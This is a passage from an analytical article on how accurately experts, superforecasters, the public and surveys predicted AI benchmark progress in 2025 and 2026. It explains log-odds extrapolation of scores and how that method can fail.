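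The misses are also related, since FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium Prize problems all test mathematics, while LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks both involve programming. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five AI Digest benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. Six misses with a correlation of 0.5 would count as fewer than two independent ones under the formula for correlated tasks. Todd's examples may amount to little more than one observation, that AI improved unusually fast in 2025 and 2026.

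"Almost everyone" also leaves out the AI Digest respondents, whose median forecasts were much closer to the actual results. They had chosen to follow a website about AI progress and expected rapid change. According to Todd, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed projected in AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*.

Todd describes company leaders as only a little too optimistic, saying that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. The upper end is three times the forecast, which is a large error for anyone planning around the date. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small unofficial record of well-known predictions, marks four of its five settled forecasts as missed. Three of the four came from company leaders, including Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Because the ledger covers the "loudest" predictions,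 company leaders probably look worse in it than they would in a random sample, but its results don't support the idea that their short-term forecasts were nearly right.

### Extrapolating a score in log-odds

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he made a forecast between the old trend and the new one. He also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

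Log-odds make the second point precise.

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 69% | 19 | 0.80 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is close in size to a rise from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as a rise from 10% to 12%. The first two rises both double the score, but a score above 50% can't double, so log-odds are used because they work along the whole scale.

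To extrapolate, a forecaster converts past scores into log-odds, draws a straight line through them and converts the result back. If the log-odds are now *L* and rise by *g* a year, the score after *t* years is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*L* + *gt*))).

Suppose a benchmark score rose from 4% to 10% in the past year, a gain of 0.98 in log-odds (the natural log of the odds). Adding 0.98 to the log-odds each year gives scores of 23%, 44%, 68% and 85% over the next four years. Adding 6 percentage points each year instead gives 16%, 22%, 28% and 34%.

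LEAP's experts seem to have expected progress on FrontierMath to slow sharply on this scale. The best score they were shown was 19%, from April 2025, and their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 31%, a rise of about 0.9 units a year. Their medians then rise by 0.5 units a year until the end of 2027 and 0.3 a year until 2030. A constant rate of 0.9 would have given 74% for 2027 and 98% for 2030. One panelist wrote that the fastest progress was over and scores were approaching the flat end of an S-curve, but an S-curve is steepest at 50%, and the score was only 19%.

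The log-odds method also helps explain why the AI Digest forecasters did better than LEAP's experts for the end of 2025. The AI Digest forecasters started from 24%, OpenAI's own result for o3, while Epoch AI's tests, which decided the outcome, gave o3 at most 18.7%. Their forecast of 40% was a log-odds gain of 0.75 from 24%. The same gain from 18.7% leads to only 33%, close to the LEAP experts' 31%. The AI Digest forecasters expected too little progress, but their starting score was too high, which made up for it.

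Even so, a straight line in log-odds would have forecast too low a score on FrontierMath. The score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year. Continuing at the same rate in log-odds gives about 68% in September 2026, far below the reported 94%, although changes to the problems could account for part of the gap.

The method can fail in at least three ways:

- **Saturation.** Some problems may be impossible to pass because their tests are wrong. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved 87% of the problems. If 87% is the real maximum, the rise from 71.7% to 80.9% in 2025 is a gain of 1.04 in log-odds of the share that can be solved. The forecasters' 88% implied an ordinary gain of 1.06, so they may have judged progress correctly and overlooked the ceiling. Epoch AI doubts that flawed problems explain the result, because it puts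 them at 5% to 10%, but OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%.
- **Changed tasks.** OSWorld's creators changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and have since rewritten the instructions for about a tenth of them. Another tenth use live data from the web. The rise from 24.5% to 72.6% is a gain of 2.1, but part of it may come from easier tasks.
- **A new kind of training.** OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, and it raised the FrontierMath score by 2.7 units within a month of the benchmark's release. No earlier trend would have predicted that. A forecaster who then assumed another 2.7 units the next month would have said 83%. The writer of Epoch AI's analysis says that he gave o3's jump too much weight and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025.

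Very low scores also make it hard to fit a line to the log-odds. A score of 2% on 300 problems is six correct answers, and one more or fewer changes the log-odds by nearly 0.2. A score of 0% has no finite log-odds, so it can't be used to fit the line.

### Mathematics, coding, cybersecurity and computer use

Forecasts about mathematics include the most accurate in the AI Digest survey and some of the least accurate anywhere. Accuracy seems to depend mainly on how far ahead people were forecasting. Forecasts of FrontierMath scores a year or less ahead were one to 14 points too low. Forecasts three years or more ahead, about the Olympiad and about FrontierMath in 2030, gave low probabilities to results that AI achieved long before the deadline.

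In coding, AI Digest respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where the score was already high, while LEAP's experts underestimated it on LiveCodeBench Pro, where the score was near zero. These errors are consistent with thinking in percentage points, which leads people to underestimate growth from a low score and overlook how slowly scores rise near the top of the scale.

In log-odds, the forecast was 1.03 too low for Cybench, the only cybersecurity benchmark, and 0.57 too low for OSWorld, the only computer-use benchmark, compared with 0.55 too high for SWE-bench Verified. The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The median respondent gave a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI thinks people underestimated how much models could help someone with only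 basic training.

### Was any group of forecasters better?

Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI results in the 2022 tournament. But over all 38 questions with known outcomes, which also covered climate and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

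LEAP's results don't support ranking superforecasters last either. The superforecasters' FrontierMath forecasts were close to the experts', their forecast for the 80% horizon was slightly higher, and they expected an eight-hour horizon two years sooner. If horizons keep growing at roughly the recent rate, the superforecasters will be more accurate than the experts on that question.

The public has done worse more consistently. Its median forecasts were lower than the experts' for both FrontierMath and METR's horizon. In the 2022 tournament's comparison, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But most of that tournament's questions were not about AI, and only one of LEAP's forecasts in the table above has reached its target date.

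People's views on how soon AI will match humans at everything do little to predict how accurate their forecasts are over a year. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected this by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest. They were slightly less accurate on the five benchmarks, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right group did. In the 2022 tournament, median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Even the medians were no more accurate than continuing the trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, but assuming no change would have been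 a very poor forecast for AI benchmarks.
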